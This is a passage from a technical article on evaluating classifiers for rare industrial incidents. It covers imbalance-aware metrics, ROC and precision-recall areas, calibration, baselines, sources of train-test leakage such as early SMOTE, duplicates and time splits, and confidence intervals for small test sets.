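Suppose a test set has 1,000 incidents, 30 of them in the rare class. A model finds 15 of the 30 and raises 30 false alarms, so TP = 15, FN = 15, FP = 30 and TN = 940. Besides accuracy, researchers commonly report these scores:

- Balanced accuracy, the average recall, is ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] for two classes. It equals (1 + Peirce's score)/2.
- F1 can also be written as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).
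- F2 gives recall more weight than F1 does: 5TP/(5TP + 4FN + FP). In this formula, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and true classes: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is Doolittle's score.

The table shows scores for this model, two slightly better versions of it, and a model that never predicts the rare class.

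| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F2 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.386 |
| Two misses corrected | 0.957 | 0.768 | 0.442 | 0.509 | 0.432 |
| Two false alarms corrected | 0.957 | 0.736 | 0.411 | 0.460 | 0.396 |
| Never predicts the rare class | 0.970 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 by convention |

Accuracy is highest for the useless model, and correcting any two errors raises it by the same 0.2 points. The other scores rise much more when the model finds two more rare cases. F2 rises by over five points, and balanced accuracy by over three, because each rare case counts 32 times as much as a common one. The difference between two published F2 scores can therefore come entirely from two predictions out of 1,000.

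Two-thirds of the model's alarms are false, yet its balanced accuracy is a respectable 0.735. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) warns against using balanced accuracy when the imbalance is extreme. With many thousands of common cases, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits but barely lowers balanced accuracy.

F1 leaves out the true negatives, so its value depends on which class the researcher treats as positive. Thavasilingam and Sivaraju's transformer collection has 592 faulty transformers and 145 healthy ones. If "faulty" is the positive class, a program that calls every transformer faulty has an F1 of 0.89, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its MCC is zero by convention. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC because it is high only when a model does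 well in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

The MCC can be unstable when the imbalance is extreme, according to *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026). Suppose a model flags only two of the 1,000 incidents. Its MCC is 0.25 if both are in the rare class, 0.12 if one is, and slightly below zero if neither is. For a small test set, the four counts in the confusion matrix are more informative than any score calculated from them.

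### Averages over several classes

With more than two classes, researchers can average a score in two ways. Macro averaging, as in the macro-F1 used earlier for accident reports, gives every class equal weight. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all classes before computing the score, so every case has equal weight. If each case belongs to exactly one class, every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Micro-F1 is then the same as accuracy, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes, and hides failure on the rare class in the same way.

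Suppose a classifier correctly identifies every fault in the IEC TC 10 transformer set except the nine partial discharges, which it labels as low-energy discharges. Its micro-F1 is 108/117, or 0.92. The F1 score is 0 for partial discharges, 0.85 for low-energy discharges and 1 for the other three classes, so macro-F1 is 0.77. Some software also offers a "weighted" average, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. Weighted F1 is 0.89 here, so it hides the failure on partial discharges almost as much as micro-F1 does.

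Macro averages are sensitive to individual cases in small classes. If the classifier identified just one of the nine partial discharges, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.77 to 0.81. Doolittle wrote that, for three or more classes, "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution". Listing the recall and number of cases for each class avoids the problem.

### The ROC and precision-recall curves

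All the scores so far depend on the decision threshold. Two curves show a model's performance at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers often summarise each curve by the area under it. The area under the ROC curve is the AUC used in earlier sections.

Suppose a model ranks ten incidents from the highest predicted probability to the lowest, and the two rare cases come second and fifth. Pairing each rare case with each of the eight common cases gives 16 pairs. The rare case in second place ranks above seven common cases, and the one in fifth place ranks above five. The ROC area is the share of pairs in which the rare case ranks higher, 12/16 = 0.75. A model that ranks cases at random scores 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate.

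The usual way to calculate the precision-recall area is average precision, the mean of the precision at the rank of each rare case. The two rare cases here rank second and fifth, so the area is (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. A random model's area is approximately the base rate, which is 0.2 here and 0.03 in the example with 1,000 incidents.

Tamascelli and colleagues found that the area under the precision-recall curve mostly fell as the number of deaths rose, and attributed this to the shortage of training examples. But in the ammonia data, a random model's area would also fall, from about 0.88 for no deaths to 0.11 for one to ten deaths and 0.01 for 10 to 100. The decline alone is therefore not evidence that the models learned less about the deadlier accidents. Subtracting the random model's area from the score, or dividing the score by it, does not solve the problem. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues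 (2024) tried both in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, and the results still depended on the base rate.

The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the software used to calculate it. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) used ten popular programs to evaluate the same classifier of blood cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. The programs differ in how they connect the points on the curve, which matters most when many cases have the same predicted probability.

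The calculation method can more than double the score of the model with 15 hits and 30 false alarms. If the model outputs only "yes" or "no", its precision-recall curve has one point at a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.33, and another at a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.03. Average precision is 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.18, but a program that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and joins the points with straight lines gives 0.42. Decision trees and small random forests produce many tied predictions, so a study that uses them should name the program and the method, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

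### Which curve suits imbalanced data

Researchers disagree about which curve to use when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves can make a poor classifier look good. In one of their simulations, a model found 500 of 1,000 rare cases and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 common cases. With 10,000 common cases, it raised 1,600 false alarms and its precision fell from 76% to 24%, but the ROC curve stayed the same.

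They also retested programs that search for a type of gene in a worm's DNA, where only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. Different programs came first depending on the curve used. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054, while the one with the best precision-recall area, 0.106, had a ROC area of 0.772.

Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve is supposed to stay the same when the mix of cases in the test set changes, because it describes only the model. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision at any point on the curve. Their argument is strong for incident databases, because a precision-recall area from a collection in which 80% of transformers are faulty is a poor guide to how the model would do on a grid where few are.

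McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, shift the question from imbalance to the kind of ranking error that matters. They found 424 papers that repeat the claim that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without any citation. Their analysis shows that both areas depend on the false-alarm rate at each rare case's score:

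ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all cases flagged)

Here π is the base rate, and the averages are taken over the rare cases. A high threshold flags only a small share of cases, so dividing by that share gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

In the ranking of ten incidents, moving the first rare case from second place to first raises the ROC area from 0.75 to 0.81 and the average precision from 0.45 to 0.70. Moving the other rare case from fifth place to fourth instead raises the ROC area by the same amount but raises the average precision only to 0.50.

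McDermott and colleagues state a theorem, which has some exceptions, that correcting an error higher in the ranking always raises the precision-recall area more than correcting one lower down. When a rare case at place k + 1 swaps places with the common case just above it, average precision rises by r / [P × k(k + 1)], where P is the number of rare cases and r is how many of them rank at least as high as this one. In a ranking of four common cases, four rare, one common and one rare, correcting the lower error therefore helps slightly more. Such exceptions occur only when rare cases are packed closely together, so the theorem is still a good guide when they are scattered.

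Based on this analysis, McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are harmful and the precision-recall area when false alarms are. But the ROC area can hide large differences in how models rank the rare cases. In an example with 30 rare and 970 common incidents, Model A ranks 15 of the rare cases above everything else and scatters the other 15 at random. Model B scatters all 30 at random among the top half of the common cases. Both have a ROC area of 0.75, but their average precision is about 0.54 for A and 0.07 for B.

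A safety team that can investigate only 15 incidents should choose A, because all 15 would be true alarms, compared with about one for B. A team that has to find all 30 rare cases should choose B, because it would have to check about 500 incidents instead of about 940. The second team would pick the wrong model if it relied on the precision-recall area, and the ROC area doesn't help either team choose.

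The team needs to know how a model performs at thresholds the plant could use. Much of the ROC area comes from thresholds that would flag hundreds of harmless incidents. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the area below a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 10%. A simpler measure is recall at the number of alarms the plant can investigate. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, favour the MCC, but calculating it also requires a threshold, so it does not determine which threshold the plant should use.

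### Scoring the probabilities

ROC and precision-recall areas depend only on the order of the cases, so dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave both unchanged. The Brier score and the log loss measure the probabilities themselves. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of the rare class, and yᵢ is 1 for a rare case and 0 for any other, then

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = average of −[yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

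A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that the score changes with the class mix, which makes it easy to misread. With 30 rare cases among 1,000 incidents, predicting 3% for every incident gives a Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. That looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the predictions don't distinguish dangerous incidents from the rest.

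To correct for this, researchers divide the model's Brier score by that of a model that always predicts the base rate, and subtract the result from 1. In the previous section's example, 10 of 1,000 releases were fatal, and the risk was 20% indoors and 0.5% outdoors. Predicting these two risks instead of the base rate lowers the Brier score by 9%, from 0.0099 to 0.0090, and the log loss by 22%, from 0.056 to 0.044. Both improvements are modest given the fortyfold difference in risk, because most releases are not fatal even indoors.

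The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If a fatal release had a predicted probability of 1%, it adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 0.1%, it adds 1.00 and 6.9. At zero, the log loss is infinite. Random forests often predict exactly zero for rare events, and software usually replaces those zeros with a tiny positive number. The forest's log loss therefore depends heavily on the number chosen. Still, a large log loss is a useful warning that a model assigned a near-zero probability to something that happened.

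### Calibration plots

A calibration plot shows whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. The engineer sorts the test cases by predicted probability, divides them into perhaps ten groups, and plots the share of rare cases in each group against the group's average predicted probability. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

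The ammonia study has enough data for roughly one such point. The 28 incidents that the network flagged had predicted probabilities of about 33%, and 29% of them caused one to ten deaths. This close match suggests good calibration only weakly, because the standard error of the 29% is about nine percentage points. The observed share is also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same incidents.

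For a rare outcome, the standard error of its observed share in a group is roughly that share divided by √k, where k is the number of rare cases in the group. Keeping the error to a quarter of the share takes about 16 rare cases per group, or 80 for a plot with five groups and 160 for one with ten. A 15% test set from the rockburst collection has about six strong rockbursts, so most points on such a plot would depend on one or two cases.

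Even with so few cases, an engineer can check whether the predicted probabilities add up to about the number of rare cases that occurred. If 30 occurred and the predictions add up to 60, the model overestimates the risk by a factor of two on average, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. This check would detect most of the distortion caused by resampling, but not errors that cancel out because the model is too high for some incidents and too low for others.

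### Baselines

A score means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial alternative. The table lists scores for some trivial alternatives on a test set of 1,000 cases, 30 of which belong to the rare class.

| Score | Trivial alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Never predict the rare class | 0.970 |
| Balanced accuracy | Always give the same answer | 0.500 |
| F1 | Flag every case | 0.058 |
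| F2 | Flag every case | 0.134 |
| ROC area | Rank at random | 0.500 |
| Precision-recall area | Rank at random | about 0.03 |
| Brier score | Predict 3% for every case | 0.029 |
| Log loss | Predict 3% for every case | 0.135 |

Beating these values shows only that the model has learned something; to be worth installing, it must also beat the method already in use. Laboratories already diagnose transformers from ratios of dissolved gases, and mining engineers grade rockburst danger by the ratio of stress to rock strength. A rockburst classifier with six features should be tested against a simple limit on the stress-to-strength ratio, using the same cases and allowing the same number of false alarms.

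Saito and Rehmsmeier's retest included RNAfold, a general program that calculates how stably an RNA molecule folds and was not designed to find the genes in question. On one of their two test sets, RNAfold had a ROC area of 0.964. Three specialised programs did better, at 0.974 to 0.992, but a fourth reached only 0.858, which would have looked like a good result without RNAfold in the comparison.

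Past records can be a strong baseline too. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (Cranmer and Desmarais, 2016) predicted serious conflicts between states. Models based only on patterns in the conflicts generally did better than models based on outside explanatory factors, and combining the two generally made predictions worse. The industrial equivalent would be to rank plants by their past incident rates, which requires exposure data but no machine learning.

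An existing rule also has an unfair advantage if its designers set its limits using cases that are now in the test set. A new model could do worse than the rule on those cases but better on new ones.

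## How test cases leak into training

A test score shows how well a model will do on new cases only if the test cases are new to the model. Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between features and outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process the data. That relationship is absent in real use, so the model does worse than it did in testing.

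### Training cases in the headline score

The simplest form of leakage is to score a model on its own training cases. In their 2025 rockburst study, Kayembe and Ferentinou report a success rate of 85.8% (218 of 254 cases), but 178 of those cases were used to train the network. It graded 165 of the training cases correctly (92.7%), 29 of the 38 validation cases (76.3%) and 24 of the 38 test cases (63.2%). Only the test figure estimates the network's accuracy on new rockbursts, and it has a wide margin of error because it is based on just 38 cases.

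Kayembe and Ferentinou trained five versions of the network:

| Features | Hidden units | Training | Validation | Test | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four measurements | 20 | 77.0% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| The four and stress/compressive strength | 50 | 83.7% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| The four and compressive/tensile strength | 80 | 80.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% | 78.0% |
| All six | 150 | 92.7% | 76.3% | 63.2% | 85.8% |
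| All six, with 80% of cases for training | 200 | 89.9% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 83.5% |

The paper prefers the fourth version of the network, which has the highest rate of correct predictions over the training and test cases combined. The smallest network did best on the test cases, with 27 correct. Its lead of three cases is weak evidence that it is better, but the pooled rate clearly favours networks that overfit, because it includes the training cases. If the hidden units form a single layer, the preferred network has 1,500 weights and the smallest has 160, for 178 training cases.

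Pooling also flatters the results for strong rockbursts, the rarest class. The network recognised 36 of the 40, a recall of 90%. But it recognised all 30 in the training set and only six of the ten in the other two sets. (The study lists these figures as precision, but their denominators are the true class sizes, so they are recall.)

Kayembe and Ferentinou publish the test result and advise caution. They attribute the drop in accuracy from training to testing to the test set's smaller size. A small test set makes a score less certain but does not lower it on average, so overfitting is a better explanation. The network may still improve on older formulas, for which they cite accuracies of 20% to 51%. The fair comparison is with the network's test accuracy of 63.2%, though this is approximate because the formulas were scored on other cases.

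They also mention forthcoming work in which they regrouped the rockbursts by their features and then predicted the new groups with 93.66% success. The classifier receives the same features that define the groups, so a high score is easy to get and is little evidence that the model can predict how violently rock will burst.

### Oversampling before the split

If researchers apply SMOTE before they split the data, the training set can include an artificial case that closely resembles a real test case.

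The two strong rockbursts in the earlier SMOTE example had stresses of 40 and 90 megapascals and rock strengths of 80 and 120. SMOTE might place an artificial case nine-tenths of the way from the first to the second, at a stress of 85 and a strength of 116. The split might then put the second rockburst in the test set and the other two cases in the training set. The artificial case, which is also labelled "strong", differs from the test case by only 5 megapascals in stress and 4 in strength, while the real training case differs by 50 and 40. A model can grade the test case correctly just by matching it to the artificial near-copy, even if stress and strength have nothing to do with rockbursts.

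Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and randomly assigned 10% to the rare class, so no model could do better than guessing. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after splitting the data into training and test sets, and 0.95 when they applied it before.

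Vandewiele and colleagues then examined research on a public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended in premature birth. Of 24 machine-learning studies that used the recordings, they considered only three sound. Eleven others had mostly excellent scores and appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of all eleven, filling in missing details as favourably as they could. They came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before the split, which gave AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for the seven studies that had reported an AUC. When they split the data first, the AUCs of the eleven methods were 0.47 to 0.62.

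Artificial cases also end up in the test set. Balancing the 38 premature births against the 262 other births takes 224 artificial cases, so about 85% of the premature births in a typical test set would be artificial.

Leakage does the most damage in small databases. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this by drawing samples of different sizes from more than 200 larger data sets. The table compares oversampling before the split with scaling the features on all the data, a much milder error.

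| Cases in the sample | AUC inflation from scaling on all data | AUC inflation from early oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.212 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.069 |

With 200 cases, a model whose true AUC is 0.70 would appear to have an AUC of about 0.88. Roth also found that SMOTE and plain copying inflate scores about equally.

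The remedy is to split the data first and oversample only the training set. In cross-validation, this means repeating the oversampling for each training portion. This discards no real cases, but it leaves SMOTE fewer to work from. If eight of the 40 strong rockbursts are in the test set, SMOTE must construct its artificial cases from the other 32.

### What rockburst studies report about the order

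*Impact of a multiple oversampling technique-based assessment framework on shallow rockburst prediction models* (Rao, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explicitly describes oversampling before splitting the data. Rao and colleagues collected 69 rockbursts from depths of up to 500 metres, ten of them strong. They expanded the collection with six oversampling methods, then randomly split each expanded set into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

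The best model reached an accuracy of 93.75% on a set expanded to 79 cases by oversampling, which corresponds to 15 of 16 test cases. Without oversampling, the same type of model scored 92.86%, or 13 of 14. Each model made one error, so the apparent gain comes only from the larger test set. Recall for strong rockbursts rose from 0.67 to 1, which corresponds to two of three cases and then three of three. Six of the 16 strong cases in the expanded set are artificial, so on average about one of the three in the test set would be too. Before tuning, five-fold cross-validation gave an accuracy of only 78.3%, even though it also used the expanded data.

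Other rockburst studies are less clear about the order:

- Wang and Dong (2024), in *Risk assessment of rockburst using SMOTE oversampling and integration algorithms*, preprocessed 301 cases with SMOTE, then tuned their models and analysed them on a test set.
- Kang and Liu (2022), in *A Machine Learning Prediction Model for Rockburst Based on Oversampling Algorithm*, applied SMOTE to the 384 cases they had collected.
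- Sun, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble stacking rockburst prediction model*, transformed the features of 275 cases and then oversampled the transformed data.

A reader cannot tell from these summaries of the methods whether the researchers had already set the test cases aside. The wording fits either order, so it is not evidence of leakage, but the reader also cannot judge how far to trust the score.

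### Scaling, selection and encoding on all the data

Kayembe and Ferentinou describe scaling their features before they describe the split. They used min-max scaling, which converts each value x to

(x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If a test case has the highest stress in the collection, it changes the scaled stress of every training case, but this change gives the model almost no information about the test case's grade. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) trained models with and without several kinds of leakage on identical splits of eight data sets. Applying another common form of scaling to all the data changed the AUC by an average of −0.01 percentage points. The order of scaling and splitting therefore probably had little effect on the rockburst results.

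Selecting features on all the data is riskier because selection uses the labels. Among many useless features, a few will match the labels of the test cases by chance, and selection favours those. Sharma added at least 150 random features to each data set and kept the best 25. Selecting them before the split raised the AUC by 1.93 points on average. Roth found an average inflation of only 0.1 points on typical tables, but 1.8 points when there was more than one feature for every ten cases. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, found a bias of up to 15 points across ten collections of medical images. This error can be much larger with a few hundred accident reports containing thousands of different words than with a rockburst table of six features.

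Test cases in incident databases can also leak into training through target encoding, which replaces each code with the share of its records that belong to the rare class. Suppose a substance appears in two records, a harmless release in the training set and a fatal one in the test set. Its encoding is 0 when calculated from the training set alone, but 0.5 when calculated from both sets, because the fatal release then raises the value of its own feature. When Sharma encoded random codes this second way, the AUC of a logistic regression rose by 5.87 points with about two records per code, but by only 0.61 points with 50.

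Engineers can avoid all three errors by deriving scaling limits, feature choices and encodings from the training set and then applying them unchanged to the test set. This does not reduce the number of cases available for training or testing.

### Duplicate events in merged collections

The rockburst collection combines 108, 82, 18 and 46 cases from four publications, for a total of 254. Kayembe and Ferentinou do not describe a check for duplicates. Duplicates remain in the data unless the four sources have no cases in common or the counts already exclude them. Some overlap is plausible because rockburst researchers often reuse published cases. If a test case has a copy elsewhere in the collection, a random split puts that copy in the training set about 70% of the time (178/253).

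Duplicates inflate the scores of some models more than others. Sharma copied 20% of the test cases into the training set, which raised AUC by 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth found the largest effects for single decision trees and for models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours. Undetected duplicates can therefore make a flexible model look better than a simple one when the flexible model has only memorised more of the training cases.

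In an accident database, engineers can look for duplicates by comparing dates, places and substances. A table of rock or gas measurements may have none of these, so they have to compare the measurements themselves and allow for rounding. The search can flag distinct cases as duplicates or miss real ones. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain scans, found both problems. One method flagged 93% of a control set that had no duplicates. Reading one collection's images with rows and columns swapped produced no matches, which would have wrongly suggested that the data had no duplicates. Similarly, a search would miss a rockburst that two sources recorded in different units. Any search is worth testing on a few known duplicates and on cases known to be distinct.

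Removing exact copies loses no information, but the drop in the number of cases can look severe. For example, a rare class with 40 records, eight of them duplicates, has only 32 events.

### Several records from one accident or site

Records can be closely related without being duplicates. For example, a fire that involved three chemicals can have three MHIDAS records with the same death toll. A random 80:20 split has only a 52% chance (0.8³ + 0.2³) of putting all three in the same set. Otherwise, the model can match a test record to a training record of the same fire and repeat its death toll. Rockbursts in one tunnel and oil samples from one transformer are related in the same way.

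The remedy is a grouped split, in which engineers label each record with its accident or site, then assign each whole group to either training or testing. In cross-validation, each group belongs to exactly one fold. Splitting by accident should be the minimum. Splitting by site is a stricter test and suits a model meant for new sites.

A grouped split keeps every record, but it can leave few rare cases in the training or test set. Suppose 40 strong rockbursts come from eight sites, one of which supplied 16. Testing on that site leaves 24 for training, while testing on a site that supplied two gives almost no information about recall. In the transformer data that Dhini and colleagues assembled, all 99 samples from the Jakarta plant were normal, so holding out that plant would measure false alarms but not recall. The published extract of the rockburst collection lists a number and a rock type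 for each case but no site, so researchers may have to return to the original publications to group the cases by site.

There is little evidence on the size of this effect. Roth could test it on only one data set of advertisement clicks, where random splitting inflated the AUC by 0.01. Most public data sets no longer contain the identifiers needed for such a test.

Whether the same person or machine can appear in both training and test data depends on how the model will be used. Berthe and colleagues deliberately kept the same footballers in both sets because they wanted to predict future injuries to those players. A grid operator that will monitor the same transformers for years can train on their earlier samples and test on later ones. A manufacturer that wants to diagnose other customers' transformers has to test on transformers that are not in the training data.

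### Attributes recorded after the outcome

Splitting the data differently cannot prevent leakage from an attribute that would be unknown when the model is used, because the test records contain that attribute too. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The MHIDAS models have a similar problem because they use the number of people evacuated as an input, which nobody can know in advance.

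Missing entries can also reveal the outcome. If investigators study fatal accidents more thoroughly than harmless ones, a record that lists a specific cause is more likely to describe a fatal accident, whatever the cause was. A model that treats "not available" as a value can learn this pattern, but the pattern is useless before an accident, when nobody has investigated anything.

Engineers can prevent this leakage by recording when each attribute becomes known and removing those that become known only after the prediction would be made. They also have to check whether investigators later corrected early entries, since the final estimate of the tons released may differ greatly from the first. Removing attributes keeps every case in the database, but the model's scores usually fall. If hardly any useful attributes remain, the database cannot support the prediction.

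### Random splits across time

A random split lets a model learn from later accidents to predict earlier ones. After a serious explosion, for example, companies may replace a type of valve and inspectors may start recording its condition. A model trained on those later records has information that nobody had before the explosion.

The simplest remedy is to train on everything before a cut-off date and test on everything after it. Berthe and colleagues made fuller use of a small number of cases when predicting player injuries. They first trained on the 2015–2018 seasons. Then, before each of the next season's 50 matches, they retrained on all data up to the previous day and predicted each player's risk of injury. All 16 injuries that season served as test cases, and each then became a training case for later matches.

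Time-ordered tests leave fewer usable test cases than most other remedies. Suppose a database gains two rare-class accidents a year for 20 years. If the first model needs 20 of them for training, only the later 20 can be test cases, while ordinary cross-validation would test all 40. The early predictions also come from models trained on about half the final number of examples, so the average score may underestimate the finished model's performance.

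Whether a time-ordered split is worth its drawbacks depends on how much conditions change over time. Roth compared random and time-ordered splits with equally large training sets. On 14 data sets with real dates, random splitting inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average, but only about eight of them showed any inflation. The inflation was among the largest for credit-card fraud, where methods keep changing. On 92 sets of currency prices, which should contain almost no predictable pattern, scores were no higher with random splitting. Chemical plants change more slowly than fraud methods, but a database that spans decades covers changes in equipment, regulation and reporting.

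### Reports that a language model has already read

A language model's training text may include accounts of the same accident it is later tested on, from the investigation, news coverage or court cases. If the model is asked how many people the accident killed, it may reproduce the answer from its training text even when the report it is given stops before the explosion. Splitting the database into training and test sets does not prevent this, because the leak happened when a company trained the model.

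The closest evidence comes from medical imaging, where *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines models that answer questions about tissue samples. On two public tests, the highest published accuracies consistently came from models whose training data contained more than 90% of the test cases. Several research teams had presented one of these tests as external validation. The comparison does not prove that the overlap caused the high scores, because the tests also differ in difficulty.

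Testing a language model without leakage requires accidents that happened after its training data ended, or internal reports that were never public. Either requirement can eliminate nearly every rare case. No MHIDAS record is recent enough to test a current language model this way. A database that gains two rare-class accidents a year would provide two test cases for a model whose training data ended a year ago. Removing names and dates from older reports keeps more cases, but an unusual sequence of events may still identify a famous accident. TabPFN avoids this leakage because its developers pretrained it on artificial tables.

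Engineers can cause a similar leak by using a language model to write extra reports for a rare class. A reworded test report is a near-copy of the original, so they should generate new reports only from the training set.

### How common leakage is

Leakage is widespread in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they had found errors in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

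These counts are not error rates, because the reviews did not sample papers uniformly. Most of the fields are medical. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a commentary on the list, suggests this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work. A short list of errors in engineering could therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage changes conclusions. They found 12 papers that had tested models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of these papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

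Three of the four errors involved filling in missing values, which matters for incident databases with many gaps. One team filled gaps in the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a data set whose gaps were already filled, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. Sharma, by contrast, found that filling gaps using all the data had almost no effect, but tested only the simplest method, which inserts the column's median. More elaborate methods estimate a missing value from the other columns, and if those include the outcome, the filled-in features will contain information about it.

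Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a form with 21 questions about how they separated the training and test data, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test cases represent the intended use. They found that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. But it depends on accurate answers, which readers can't verify unless the researchers also share their code and data.

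## How much a score from a few test cases can tell

Even without leakage, a test score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test set. Suppose a model's true recall is 60% and the test set has ten rare cases. The model will find six on average, but it has a 17% chance of finding four or fewer and a 17% chance of finding eight or more.

Recall is the proportion of rare test cases that the model identifies correctly, so its uncertainty depends on how many of those cases there are. For a true recall p and n rare cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The evaluation set in the 2022 MHIDAS study has 1,872 records, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 1.4 percentage points. But only seven of those records are accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the other 1,865 do not reduce the uncertainty in the recall for that class.

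### Three intervals for a proportion

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which it does so is the method's coverage. If a model finds x of n rare cases, its observed recall is r = x/n, and the textbook method, the normal interval, is

r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

This formula calculates the standard error from the observed recall, as if that were the true one. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true recall, calculates the standard error for each, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed recall. The result is

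(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± [1.96√n/(n + 3.84)] × √(r(1 − r) + 0.96/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a model found x cases, the lower limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding x or more, and the upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding x or fewer.

The normal interval fails most obviously when a model finds every rare case. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If each test has 20 rare cases, a model with a true recall of 90% will find them all in 12% of tests, and the normal interval will then exclude the true recall. Its coverage in this example is 88%, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval and 99% for Clopper-Pearson.

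Adding cases does not steadily improve the normal interval's coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that for a true proportion of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. For a true proportion of 0.5%, such as a low false-alarm rate, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 cases to 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 cases, an interval calculated from a single false alarm ends just below 0.5% and so no longer contains the true rate.

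Recent advice comes mostly from researchers who test language models, since many of their specialised test sets are small too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests of 15 to 100 cases with true proportions from 2% to 98%. With 15 cases, the normal interval contained the true proportion 69% of the time on average, and the Wilson interval 96%. With 100 cases, the figures were 91% and 95%. The normal interval did worse in these simulations than it would for a recall near 50%, because many of the proportions were extreme, but it was also too narrow on samples from real test results.

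Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for small samples, as do Brown and colleagues, who call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is usually well above 95%. But Clopper-Pearson is the only one of the three methods that guarantees at least 95% coverage, which is a good reason to use it when overconfidence could be dangerous.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. That rule would exclude most of the rare-class results in this field, including the 14 fatal accidents in the ammonia study. A Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number of independent cases, and its width shows how uncertain the score is.

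### Intervals for published results

The table gives 95% intervals for results from earlier sections.

| Result | Count | Score | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockbursts graded correctly by Kayembe and Ferentinou's network, test set | 24 of 38 | 63% | 48–78% | 47–77% | 46–78% |
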